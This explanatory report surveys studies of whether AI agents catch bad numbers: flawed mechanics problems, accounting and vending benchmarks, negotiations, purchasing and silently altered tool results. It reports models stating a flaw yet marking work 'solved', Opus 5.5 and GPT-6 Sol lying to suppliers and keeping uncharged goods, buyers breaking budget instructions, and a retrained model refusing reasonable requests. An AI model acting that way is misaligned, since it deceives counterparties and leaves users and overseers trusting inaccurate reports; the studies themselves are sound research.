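An agent that spots a wrong number still has to tell somebody and change what it does. Most tests so far gave credit for mentioning a flaw, whatever the model did next. In October 2026, Yang and Wang published a study that scored the mention and the action that followed separately.

### Problems with no solution

Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a flawed version of it. The instructions didn't mention flaws. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and a model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

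There were five kinds of flaw, with six pairs of each. In the first, a beam carries more than its collapse load, and in the second, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed. In the third, a strip described as a snap-action switch is too flat to snap. In the fourth, a disk is said to be tight on its shaft after a spin test that must have loosened it. In the fifth, a gauge reading contradicts the way a beam has to move.

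To prove that the flawed situations were impossible, Yang and Wang solved each problem by two independent methods, which had to agree to one part in a million. Each solution gave a limit, such as the collapse load or the bursting speed, and the flawed twin exceeded it. For three of the five kinds of problem, they also ran every flawed one through OpenSees, a program that engineers use to simulate structures in earthquakes. The simulated beams collapsed before reaching the stated load.

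The gauge problem is worth following in detail. A beam 7.8 metres long lies on ground that can push it up but can't pull it down. It carries a load of 130 kilonewtons near the middle and a much heavier one, 510 kilonewtons, towards the right end. The beam comes to rest in the shape that minimises the energy

½∫EI(w″)² dx + ½∫k⟨w⟩² dx − ΣPᵢw(xᵢ),

where w is how far down each point has moved, EI is the stiffness of the beam, k is the stiffness of the ground and the Pᵢ are the loads. The first term is the energy stored in bending the beam, and the second is the energy stored in squeezing the ground. The brackets mean that w counts only where it's positive, since the beam doesn't squeeze ground it has lifted away from. The last term is the work done by the loads. This function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so there is only one possible resting shape. In that shape the left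 2.15 metres of the beam is in the air and the left end has risen by 3.49 millimetres. The gauge in the valid problem shows this rise. In the flawed twin, it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres.

GPT-6 Astra calculated the rise, wrote that it contradicted the gauge and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, but solved the problem without the gauge and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 noted that a lifted end couldn't give a downward reading and concluded that the end must have stayed on the ground. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its answer on it.

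Sonnet 5 came closest to the truth without reaching it. It made the right comparison, then trusted the wrong number.

### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

The table gives each model's results on the 30 pairs. The last column counts every reply that named the planted flaw, whether or not the model then rejected the problem.

| Model | Valid problems solved | Flawed twins rejected | Flaw stated |
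|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 |
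| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

(The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b aren't evidence of checking. Each time, it complained only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, and it also rejected 14 of the valid problems.)

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a total of 12 flawed twins. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, so the failures weren't due to missing knowledge. In 11 replies, the model answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these replies ignored the gauge, as Fable 5.1 had. In two, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry, and in one, Fable 5.1 treated the loosened disk as loose. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 mixed up the two loads and gave an answer that doesn't fit any possible state of the beam.

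Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, and in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. A purchasing agent that did the same would warn that an order was absurd and then place it unchanged.

An engineer who read the 11 corrected answers in full would learn about the problem, but software would probably miss it. Each reply ended with a block of structured data containing the status, a reason and the numbers, and a program that processes many replies would normally read only that block. It would find "solved" and a set of numbers, and pass them on. A program that also read the reason field would have caught six of the 11 corrections. The other five appeared only in the text above the block, partly because the form required a reason only when the status was "cannot solve".

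The same thing could easily happen in a café. Suppose the owner types 300 litres of milk instead of 30. The agent writes that 300 can't be right, puts 30 on the order form and marks the form as ready. The ordering software processes the form without anyone reading the agent's comment, so the owner is no better off than if the agent had changed the number silently.

Recent models appear to miss some flaws, as well as noticing others without reporting them. Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of more standard problems, some with missing data or a false premise. In 60 replies to the flawed twins, the same three models failed to reject the problem 23 times, and they stated the flaw in only 11 of those 23 replies.

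### Offering the word "flawed"

About a day later, Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with the original form and a new version that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. Neither version told the models to look for flaws. Each cell in the table gives the result for the original form first, then the new one. The last column counts pairs in which the model both solved the valid problem and rejected the flawed one.

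| Model | Pairs | Flawed twins rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new form helped Opus 5 without hurting its results on valid problems. The other three models each solved four or five fewer valid problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also each rejected two valid problems, though neither had rejected any before. Sonnet 5.5 had so little room to improve that it ended up one pair worse off.

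Opus 5's score of 12 on the original form is surprisingly low, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Anthropic may have changed the model in between, or its behaviour may vary that much from run to run. The comparison between the two forms is still fair, since both ran over the same period. It is less reliable for Sonnet 5, because a usage quota cut its run short and six of its 16 attempts at flawed twins on the original form ended without a reply.

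These results may not apply to purchasing, because the models had no tools and none of the problems involved a price. The flaws also took a long calculation to find, unlike gross errors. Eight of the 12 misses by the three recent models came from the gauge problem, where it is natural to ignore one bad reading.

The coding of the misses may also contain errors. Two AI models judged whether each reply had stated the flaw, and a third settled their disagreements. All three were among the 14 models tested. They weren't told which model had written each reply, but no human expert checked their work. The finding about corrected answers is more reliable because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in those replies with the solutions to the corrected problems.

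### Making the books balance

Bookkeeping is closer to what a shop's agent does, and it has a built-in sanity check, because two records of the same money have to agree. When they don't, a bookkeeper should find out why rather than take the lazy option of changing an entry until the difference disappears.

The research team Penrose Labs built a test called AccountingBench from a year of a real software company's financial data. Models had to close the company's books month by month, and the test compared their figures with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's figures after the first month, but their balances were later off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions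 before they understood them, struggled to correct the mistakes and eventually gave up.

This can happen without a large error in any single month. A discrepancy that grew by 1 per cent a month would reach almost 13 per cent in a year. A check for tenfold errors would miss it, but comparing the books with the bank statement should reveal it long before it reached half a million dollars. These were 2025 models, and newer ones have replaced them.

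A larger test from July 2026 shows that the difficulty hasn't gone away. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks for ten fictional companies, whose files contained deliberate contradictions. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56 per cent of the marking criteria. Each model tried each task eight times, and none got everything right all eight times on more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks. The scores are low partly because the team chose tasks that earlier leading models had done badly on.

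Benchek and colleagues then classified 74 failures by the three best models. In seven of them, the model worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, divided a cost correctly and then rescaled the shares. Fable 5 made a different kind of mistake when it released $15,000 that a donor had restricted. The release needed the donor's written permission, but the model accepted a programme director's report instead.

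In one case, a check passed for the wrong reason. A law firm sometimes pays costs that its client will later repay, and it should record these as money owed to it. Muse Spark compared two records of such costs, found $0 in both, and reported that they agreed and that the accounts needed no correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of these costs as ordinary expenses, so they were missing from both records. The model had retrieved the bills, but it never opened the document showing that the firm could recover the money.

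The test left out tasks that required asking a person a question, so it can't show whether a model would have raised any doubts it had, as a bookkeeper often should.

The best evidence that models force books to balance comes from *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models bundles of business documents, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted each other, for instance because an invoice's total was wrong. The correct response was to flag the contradiction, name its type and leave the accounts blank. The models recognised that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts, or 80 per cent, and named the right type in 994. This is a good result, but the answer form had a field for contradictions, which hinted that there might be some.

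In a smaller experiment, software added up the model's entries and showed it where the totals differed from the balance sheet it had reported. For example, the model might see that it had reported $48,500 in current assets while its entries came to $51,300. It then had one chance to revise its answer. On sound documents, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models that received this feedback.

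The software hurt performance on the 23 contradictory bundles. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified 12 fewer contradictions with the software than without it, Qwen 3 four fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash three fewer, though the drop for Gemini could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of differences pushes a model to make the totals agree when it should be checking whether the documents conflict. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because they describe it happening when the model hadn't flagged the contradiction in its first answer, and those cases would have counted as misses without the software too.

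An owner could create the same problem with a well-meant alert. Suppose a supplier bills for ten cases of juice and the delivery note lists eight. If the alert shows only that the totals don't match, the agent can clear it by recording that ten cases arrived. The books then balance, and the shop pays for two cases it never received.

### Requests that make no sense

No one pressured the models in these tests, whereas customers talked Anthropic's shopkeeper into discounts. In their medical experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the models for a persuasive letter that blamed a brand-name drug for new side effects and recommended the generic version, which is the same drug.

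GPT-4 and GPT-4o each went from refusing none of the 50 requests to refusing 47 when they were told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts. Chen and colleagues also tested permission on its own, and GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from permission to refuse.

Permission to refuse made little difference alone to Meta's Llama 3 models. With the reminder added, the smaller of the two refused without explaining what was wrong with the request in 33 of 50 cases, up from one. The prompt seems to have led it to refuse without connecting the refusal to the fact that the drugs were the same. A shop owner who got such a refusal would know that the order hadn't gone through but not what to fix.

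Whether such a request is absurd can depend on a single fact. A letter recommending the generic version of a drug makes sense if the manufacturer has recalled the branded one. Chen and colleagues tested two retrained models for false alarms with 20 reasonable requests, some based on real recalls, and the retrained Llama model complied with only 12. The training used only drug names, yet it also made the models refuse illogical requests about singers, writers and places, which suggests that they learned a general habit of objecting.

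A user can also make a model's answers worse just by stating an absurd number. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models that could normally do simple arithmetic became much worse at it after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

### Why models carry on

Deference is a good explanation for the drug letters but a less convincing one for the mechanics problems. No user expressed an opinion or asked for a favour in those problems, although a model might treat the problem statement as something the user believes.

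Reducing deference may not be enough to make models refuse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes internal interventions that made models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The models didn't consistently refuse more harmful requests. Making them more sycophantic also had little effect on refusals. The requests were dangerous rather than impossible, so the result may not carry over to bad orders. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a less sycophantic agent will stop more of its owner's mistakes.

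Habits learned from exam questions fit the mechanics results better. The eight replies that ignored the gauge gave the correct answers to the valid version of the problem. If an examiner had mistyped the reading, those replies would have earned full marks, while "cannot solve" would have earned none. A model trained on thousands of exam questions, a few of them with typing errors, could easily learn to correct the error and answer the question.

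But a sensible assistant might do the same. Gauges break, and somebody who asks for a long calculation and includes one bad reading probably wants the calculation, with a note about the reading. "Cannot solve" is also an odd report from a model that has just solved everything except the faulty part. "Flawed" was accurate, which would explain why the new form made such a difference to Opus 5. Lack of permission can't have been the problem, because the original form already allowed the models to refuse.

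This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also went from 9 rejections to 30, and in most of its earlier misses it hadn't stated the flaw at all. The new form must also have led it to check. Quietly correcting a flaw isn't always sensible, either. Someone who plans to load a beam past the point of collapse needs to be told to stop, and an answer marked "solved" with figures for a smaller load doesn't tell them that.

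Yang and Wang's form didn't include a third option, "solved after a correction". Adding it would help to separate these explanations. A model trying to give users what they need should choose that option and say what it had changed, while a model deferring to the user or answering as if in an exam would have no particular reason to stop reporting "solved".

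## Do stronger models check more?

The newest Claude models rejected far more of the flawed mechanics problems than Opus 4.8 did, which supports the view that gross errors are a temporary weakness. The better second phase of Anthropic's shop also supports it, although by then the agent had better tools as well as a better model. Simulated businesses allow a cleaner comparison because every model gets the same tools and starting money.

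### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the successor to the simulation that preceded Anthropic's shop. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses this payment more than ten days in a row. The model is told that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

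Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and others make an attractive offer and then try to change the terms. Honest suppliers also start with high prices and expect the model to bargain. Any supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

Models differ widely in what they will pay. In examples from Andon Labs, one model accepted $2.40 for a can of soda and another demanded $0.50 to $0.60. The first price is four to five times the second, which is less than a tenfold error. But a buyer could question it without knowing the wholesale trade, because supermarkets usually sell soda for much less than $2.40 a can. If a vending machine charges $3, the margin is 20 per cent at the higher cost and at least 80 per cent at the lower one.

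The table gives average final balances over five or six runs. Most come from two Andon Labs sources, its leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results from mid-November.

| Family | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 Carbon: $16,484 |
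| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GLM | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |

The best models have clearly improved. Grok 4.3 ended the year with less than a tenth of its starting money, while Grok 4.7 ended it with 21 times its starting money. Andon Labs fits a line through the record-holders and finds that the record rises by $822 a month. However, this line can only go up, because it leaves out every new model that falls short of the record.

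Models also have plenty of room to improve. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, almost four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. The estimate doesn't come from a person playing the game.

### Strong models that did worse

Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5, so the drop may be due to chance. The drop is clearer for Opus 4.8, which did much worse than the earlier Opus and Sonnet models in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.

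In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". That's 18 times its starting money and more than four-fifths of Opus 4.7's average final balance. Comparing the fee with what one vending machine can earn should have been enough to reject it, whatever the supplier promised.

Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled faster and the software condensed the conversation more than twice as often. Each time, the model may have lost details such as earlier prices. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

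Results from the first version of the test are evidence against this. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found no clear link between a model's failures and when its context window filled up. But it tested much older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8's improvement when it reasoned less is more direct evidence about that model.

Memory is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it finished well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and lowering the setting made little difference. Fable 5.1 then made less than half as much money as Opus 5.

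Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models, but it came twelfth. 新智元 reports that it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods because it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also had memory problems. It correctly identified the task as a test and recalled from the original paper that every product has a reference price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and its trading partners as possibly fake.

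An agent can distrust everyone it deals with and still not compare a quote with what the goods normally cost. This agent's suspicion did not get it a better price. If anything, its caution raised the price by keeping its orders small.

### What else moves the balance

The final balance is a poor measure of price checking. Suppose a well-stocked machine sells 20 cans a day at $3 each, or 7,300 cans a year. If each can costs $1, the year's profit is 7,300 × $2, minus $730 in fees, or $13,870. An agent that pays 40 per cent more for each can makes $10,950. So does an agent that checks every price and pays $1 but leaves the machine empty for a fifth of the year. Opus 4.8 overpaid for its stock and also often left the machine mostly empty.

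Models can also earn more by lying. Opus 5.5 told one supplier it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying another supplier $1.35. The first supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost by about a quarter. In another run, the model multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as an earlier supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Some of its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol may have come from this conduct.

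Opus 5.5's lies are evidence that it has a good sense of price, because probably nobody would have believed it was paying 10 cents a can. But they don't show that it applies the same judgement to the quotes it receives.

Andon Labs writes that "Models misremember prices all the time", so it calls a false price a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. An honest mistake also undermines a sanity check, because an agent that remembers paying $2 when it paid $1 will think $1.90 is a bargain.

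Andon Labs has the emails, so it could easily measure price checking more directly by counting how often each model accepted a quote of more than, say, three times the usual wholesale price. That would separate the models that missed bad prices from those that failed to refill the machine.

### Sales below cost and purchases over budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted bad deals directly in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, at five different budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

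The seller had instructions not to accept a price below cost, and the buyer had instructions not to go over budget. Each agent only had to compare the offer with a number in its instructions, and didn't need to know what a car or a house is worth. The table shows how often each model failed to make that comparison.

| Model | Sold below cost | Bought over budget |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 3.0% |
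| o3 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 11.8% |

The two weakest models did much worse than the rest, which supports the idea that progress helps. The pattern is less consistent among the better models. The strongest bargainer, o3, went over budget about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Bargaining well and staying within a limit are partly separate skills, which is another reason not to judge price checking by a final balance.

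The lowest budget was 80 per cent of the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both sides and the right outcome was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5 per cent of the time. Even o4-mini occasionally sold below cost at this budget, though it never did at any other. This resembles the flawed maths problems, where models often gave a bad answer rather than none.

Some buyers made a different mistake when their budget was 20 per cent above the retail price: they paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, although its instructions said not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to the budget, and the buyer accepted without objecting, even though its instructions included the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this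 way.

These were small errors. A buyer that stayed within the largest budget could pay at most 20 per cent above retail, which is not absurd for a used car. Another weakness is that GPT-4o decided whether each conversation had ended in a deal, and at what price. Misreading just one conversation in 200 could produce some of the rates below 1 per cent. Newer models have also replaced all nine.

Weaker models got worse deals against a stronger one even when no one broke a limit. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, weaker sellers earned about 9.5 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did as the seller. When it was the seller, weaker buyers paid roughly 2 per cent more. Bigger models in the Qwen2.5 family also got better prices than smaller ones, though that comparison covers only one company's models.

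### Ordering at a wrong price

In the negotiations, the agent's instructions included the limit, and stronger models mostly stayed within it. Besanson's purchasing experiment tests agents when the evidence is somewhere they can't see.

The agent has to decide how much stock to buy for a single period before it knows the demand. This is the newsvendor problem, named after someone who buys the day's papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. In the textbook version, if the selling price is p and the unit cost is c, the most profitable order is the one that covers demand with probability

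(p − c)/p.

Suppose a café buys buns at $1, sells them at $4, and is equally likely to need any number from 0 to 100. It should cover demand on three-quarters of days, so it should order 75. If it relies on an old record that lists the cost as $2, it will aim to cover demand on only half of days and order 50. Nothing about that order looks strange, but it lowers the average profit from $112.50 a day to $100.

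Besanson fed the agent wrong prices and compared each order with the one the same agent placed when given the true price and the same demand. An order counted as bad if the wrong price made it at least 0.5 per cent more costly. That threshold is low, so many of the bad orders may have been only slightly worse than the right ones. When Besanson raised the threshold in a calculation that closely matches the experiment, the share of bad orders fell from about 62 per cent to as low as 33 per cent.

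The test covered four Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most expensive costs about 15 times as much to run as the cheapest. Wrong prices led to bad orders 60 per cent of the time with Haiku 4.5 and 62 per cent with Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the models flagged a problem with the data. Signs of doubt in their replies distinguished wrong prices from right ones no better than chance.

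An earlier trial with Sonnet 5 shows why wrong prices do more harm to a good purchaser. With basic instructions, the model's orders hardly changed with the price, so wrong prices caused no bad orders, although the orders were poor even at the true prices, costing $2,520 more than the best possible ones. When the instructions spelled out the ordering policy, the model followed the price almost exactly, and 42 per cent of the wrong prices led to bad orders. A program that always placed the ideal order for the price it was shown had almost the same rate, 43 per cent.

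Both trials used the same model, so the instructions made the difference. This matters for interpreting the main result, for which Besanson gave all four models the ordering policy. Two models that correctly apply the same formula to the same price will place the same order, even if one costs more to run. Besanson also predicted the rates of bad orders using a calculation that included no information about the model, and the predictions were off by only 1.5 percentage points on average. If every model can follow the formula and none can see that the price is wrong, their rates of bad orders are almost certain to be similar.

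The experiment gave stronger models almost no opportunity to show more care than weak ones, so the result doesn't establish that they are no more careful. All four models were also Claude models, and Besanson doesn't claim that the result holds for other companies' models or other tasks.

### Which errors the gate caught

Besanson's gate reads the information attached to each record, such as its date and source, and takes replacement values from a separate store. The table compares the gate with a checker that was given only the record's contents. Both were tested on 100 faulty records of each type.

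| Type of error | Caught by contents-only checker | Caught by gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed record format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Old record that a newer one has replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between sources | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier entries with different terms | 0% | 0% |
| Silent change of unit | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible outlier | 0% | 0% |

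The gate caught every error of five types but missed those of three others, because it had no rule for units or outliers and didn't compare duplicate entries filed under different keys. Neither system rejected any sound records. The gate also needs accurate labels, and it detected far fewer outdated prices when Besanson erased the dates.

The gate had no rule for units, so it missed every unit change. These changes accounted for 83 per cent of the money that a perfect gate could have saved, and as a result the gate saved nothing overall. Besanson had predicted that it would recover at least 80 per cent of the losses. With unit changes excluded, it recovered 62 per cent.

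The models' failure to flag outdated prices is little evidence about whether they use common sense, because a price that was right four months ago is rarely a gross error. Like the $60 price of the tungsten cube, it looks normal to anyone who sees only the number.

Missing a unit change is harder to excuse. The 60 to 62 per cent figure combines unit changes with outdated prices, replaced records and outliers. A price that switches from one can to a case of 24 rises by a factor of 24, and anyone who knows roughly what a can costs should notice. A switch from pounds to kilograms changes the price by a factor of only 2.2. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the size of the changes. Besanson says only that the settings are assumed defaults, because no public data show how often such errors happen in practice.

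The heavy losses suggest that the unit changes were fairly large. If they were, and if the records made clear what the product was, the complete absence of flags would be a bad sign even for Fable 5. A better test would name a familiar product, multiply its price by factors from 2 to 1,000, and count how often each model flagged the price. At the high end, such as $1,000 for a can of soda, a missing date couldn't explain a model's failure to flag the price.

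## Telling the agent, or a second model, to check

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent to check its numbers, or to have another model review its work. Unlike Besanson's gate, a model could in principle catch an error that no programmer had foreseen, but this depends on the model's judgement. Anthropic tried both in the second phase of its office shop.

### Procedures and a manager

Besides adding the inventory system that always showed the agent what it had paid, Anthropic required the agent to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among its most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters" because, with checklists, employees don't have to remember every past mistake.

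Showing the agent the cost gives it a reference value. Requiring research makes it look up a price before every quote, so it no longer has to notice that a quote needs checking.

The manager, another agent named Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets and had to approve all financial decisions. It demanded a margin of at least 50 per cent, so the shopkeeper could check that any quote was at least twice the cost.

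After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager, which denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment, approved about eight times as many, which implies at least 800 or so approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund can cost more than the discount it replaces. Suppose the shop buys a T-shirt for $10 and sells it for $20, a margin of 50 per cent. A 25 per cent discount would leave a profit of $5, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the shirt would turn the sale into a loss of $10. The sale would still meet the manager's rule, which covers only the price. Some of the refunds may have been fair, for example if an order never arrived. Still, Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money in spite of its manager.

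The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. The manager had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, chosen $0.65, and correctly calculated that 400 pounds would cost $260. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. The numbers were fine, so a sanity check wouldn't have caught the problem, and the second agent missed it too.

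The manager also made an arithmetic mistake. It told the shopkeeper that revenue was $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25. The gap was really $12,350.80, so the manager was wrong by $63.55, or about half a per cent. No sanity check would catch that, because $12,287.25 is a believable answer. The error only shows up if the subtraction is redone, which a spreadsheet can do easily.

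These results don't isolate the effect of any single change, because Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. To measure the effect of requiring research, Anthropic would have had to run two shops on the same model and apply the rule in only one.

### An instruction to verify, or just another try

Tao and Yin (2026) made a controlled comparison of this kind in *When Tools Silently Lie*, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. An agent uses a tool to answer questions about small tables of data on things like sales, stock and clinics. Software alters the tool's result before the agent sees it but leaves the table intact, so the agent can find the right answer by looking at the table again.

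The alterations are all silent errors. In one task, store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result gives that figure to store A. Other alterations multiply a total, use the wrong denominator, convert units incorrectly or supply an outdated column description.

Tao and Yin gave 118 of these tasks to a GPT model in three kinds of agent software. The model completed 92 to 99 per cent of them when tool results were correct and 59 to 67 per cent when the results were altered, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the software.

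Multiplied totals were the most damaging alteration in a wider comparison that included Claude and Qwen models. On average, agents that received one repeated it without any check 62 per cent of the time, even though the numerical tables had no more than 12 rows. This isn't necessarily a failure of common sense, because the alterations were meant to look plausible and an invented shop's revenue could easily be twice the figure in the table.

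Tao and Yin then compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks. The software altered only the first suitable result in each run.

| Method | What happens | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The agent answers once | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | The agent starts again without seeing its first answer, and the second answer counts | 100% | 36 seconds |
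| Instruction to verify | The agent gets its first answer as an untrusted claim and checks it against the data | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Checklist | As above, with a list of things to check, including units, ranges, denominators and dates | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist raised the completion rate from 89 to 97 per cent, but the plain second attempt did at least as well, so there's no sign that the list itself helped. An agent with the checklist also gets another chance to read the table, and the later readings were correct because the software altered only one result. The plain second attempt is the right control because it gives the agent that extra chance without the list.

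The 90 per cent for the instruction to verify is probably too low. When two people independently scored answers to 20 tasks, the single attempt got 80 per cent right with altered results, the checklist 95 per cent, and the other two methods 100 per cent. The scoring software had given the instruction to verify only 80 per cent on the same tasks, because it marked some correct answers wrong. The human scores confirm that a second attempt helps, but they don't show that telling an agent to verify is worse than letting it start again.

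The data an agent receives when it checks its answer matters more than how it was told to check. In a smaller experiment, Tao and Yin asked agents 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. When agents received correct data on the second attempt, those that started afresh were right 48 times out of 48, and those that reviewed their first attempt were right 47 times. When the software had altered every copy of the answer, both groups scored zero.

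The same problem appeared in the main tasks when the software could also alter later results, with a probability between 25 and 100 per cent. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a genuine check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring software could find the correct answer in what the agent saw in only one of them. So most of these agents had gone back to a faulty source and got another faulty result, rather than ignoring good evidence.

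Faults in a shop often persist like this. If a stock database lists costs in cents and the agent takes them for dollars, rereading a cost of 4250 won't reveal that it means $42.50. To catch the mistake, the agent needs a reference value from outside the record, such as its own rough idea of what the item costs. A sanity check can therefore catch an error that rereading misses, provided the agent actually makes the comparison.

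### How well agents check their own work

Many agents already check their work without being told to. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents attempting 89 computing tasks by typing commands. For each run, they recreated the state of the computer at the moment the agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

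The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 per cent of runs, although their basic instructions didn't ask them to. They caught 61 per cent of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. They passed 90 per cent of the correct ones.

Even so, only 52 per cent of the solutions that passed were correct, because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong. Of the 55 that passed, 29 were right and 26 were wrong.

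In a shop where nearly every order is correct, most of the same checker's alarms would instead be false. If 1 per cent of orders were wrong, more than 99 per cent of the orders it passed would be correct, but only about 6 per cent of those it flagged would be wrong. Checking a price is very different from testing a program, so a real shop's figures could be much better or worse.

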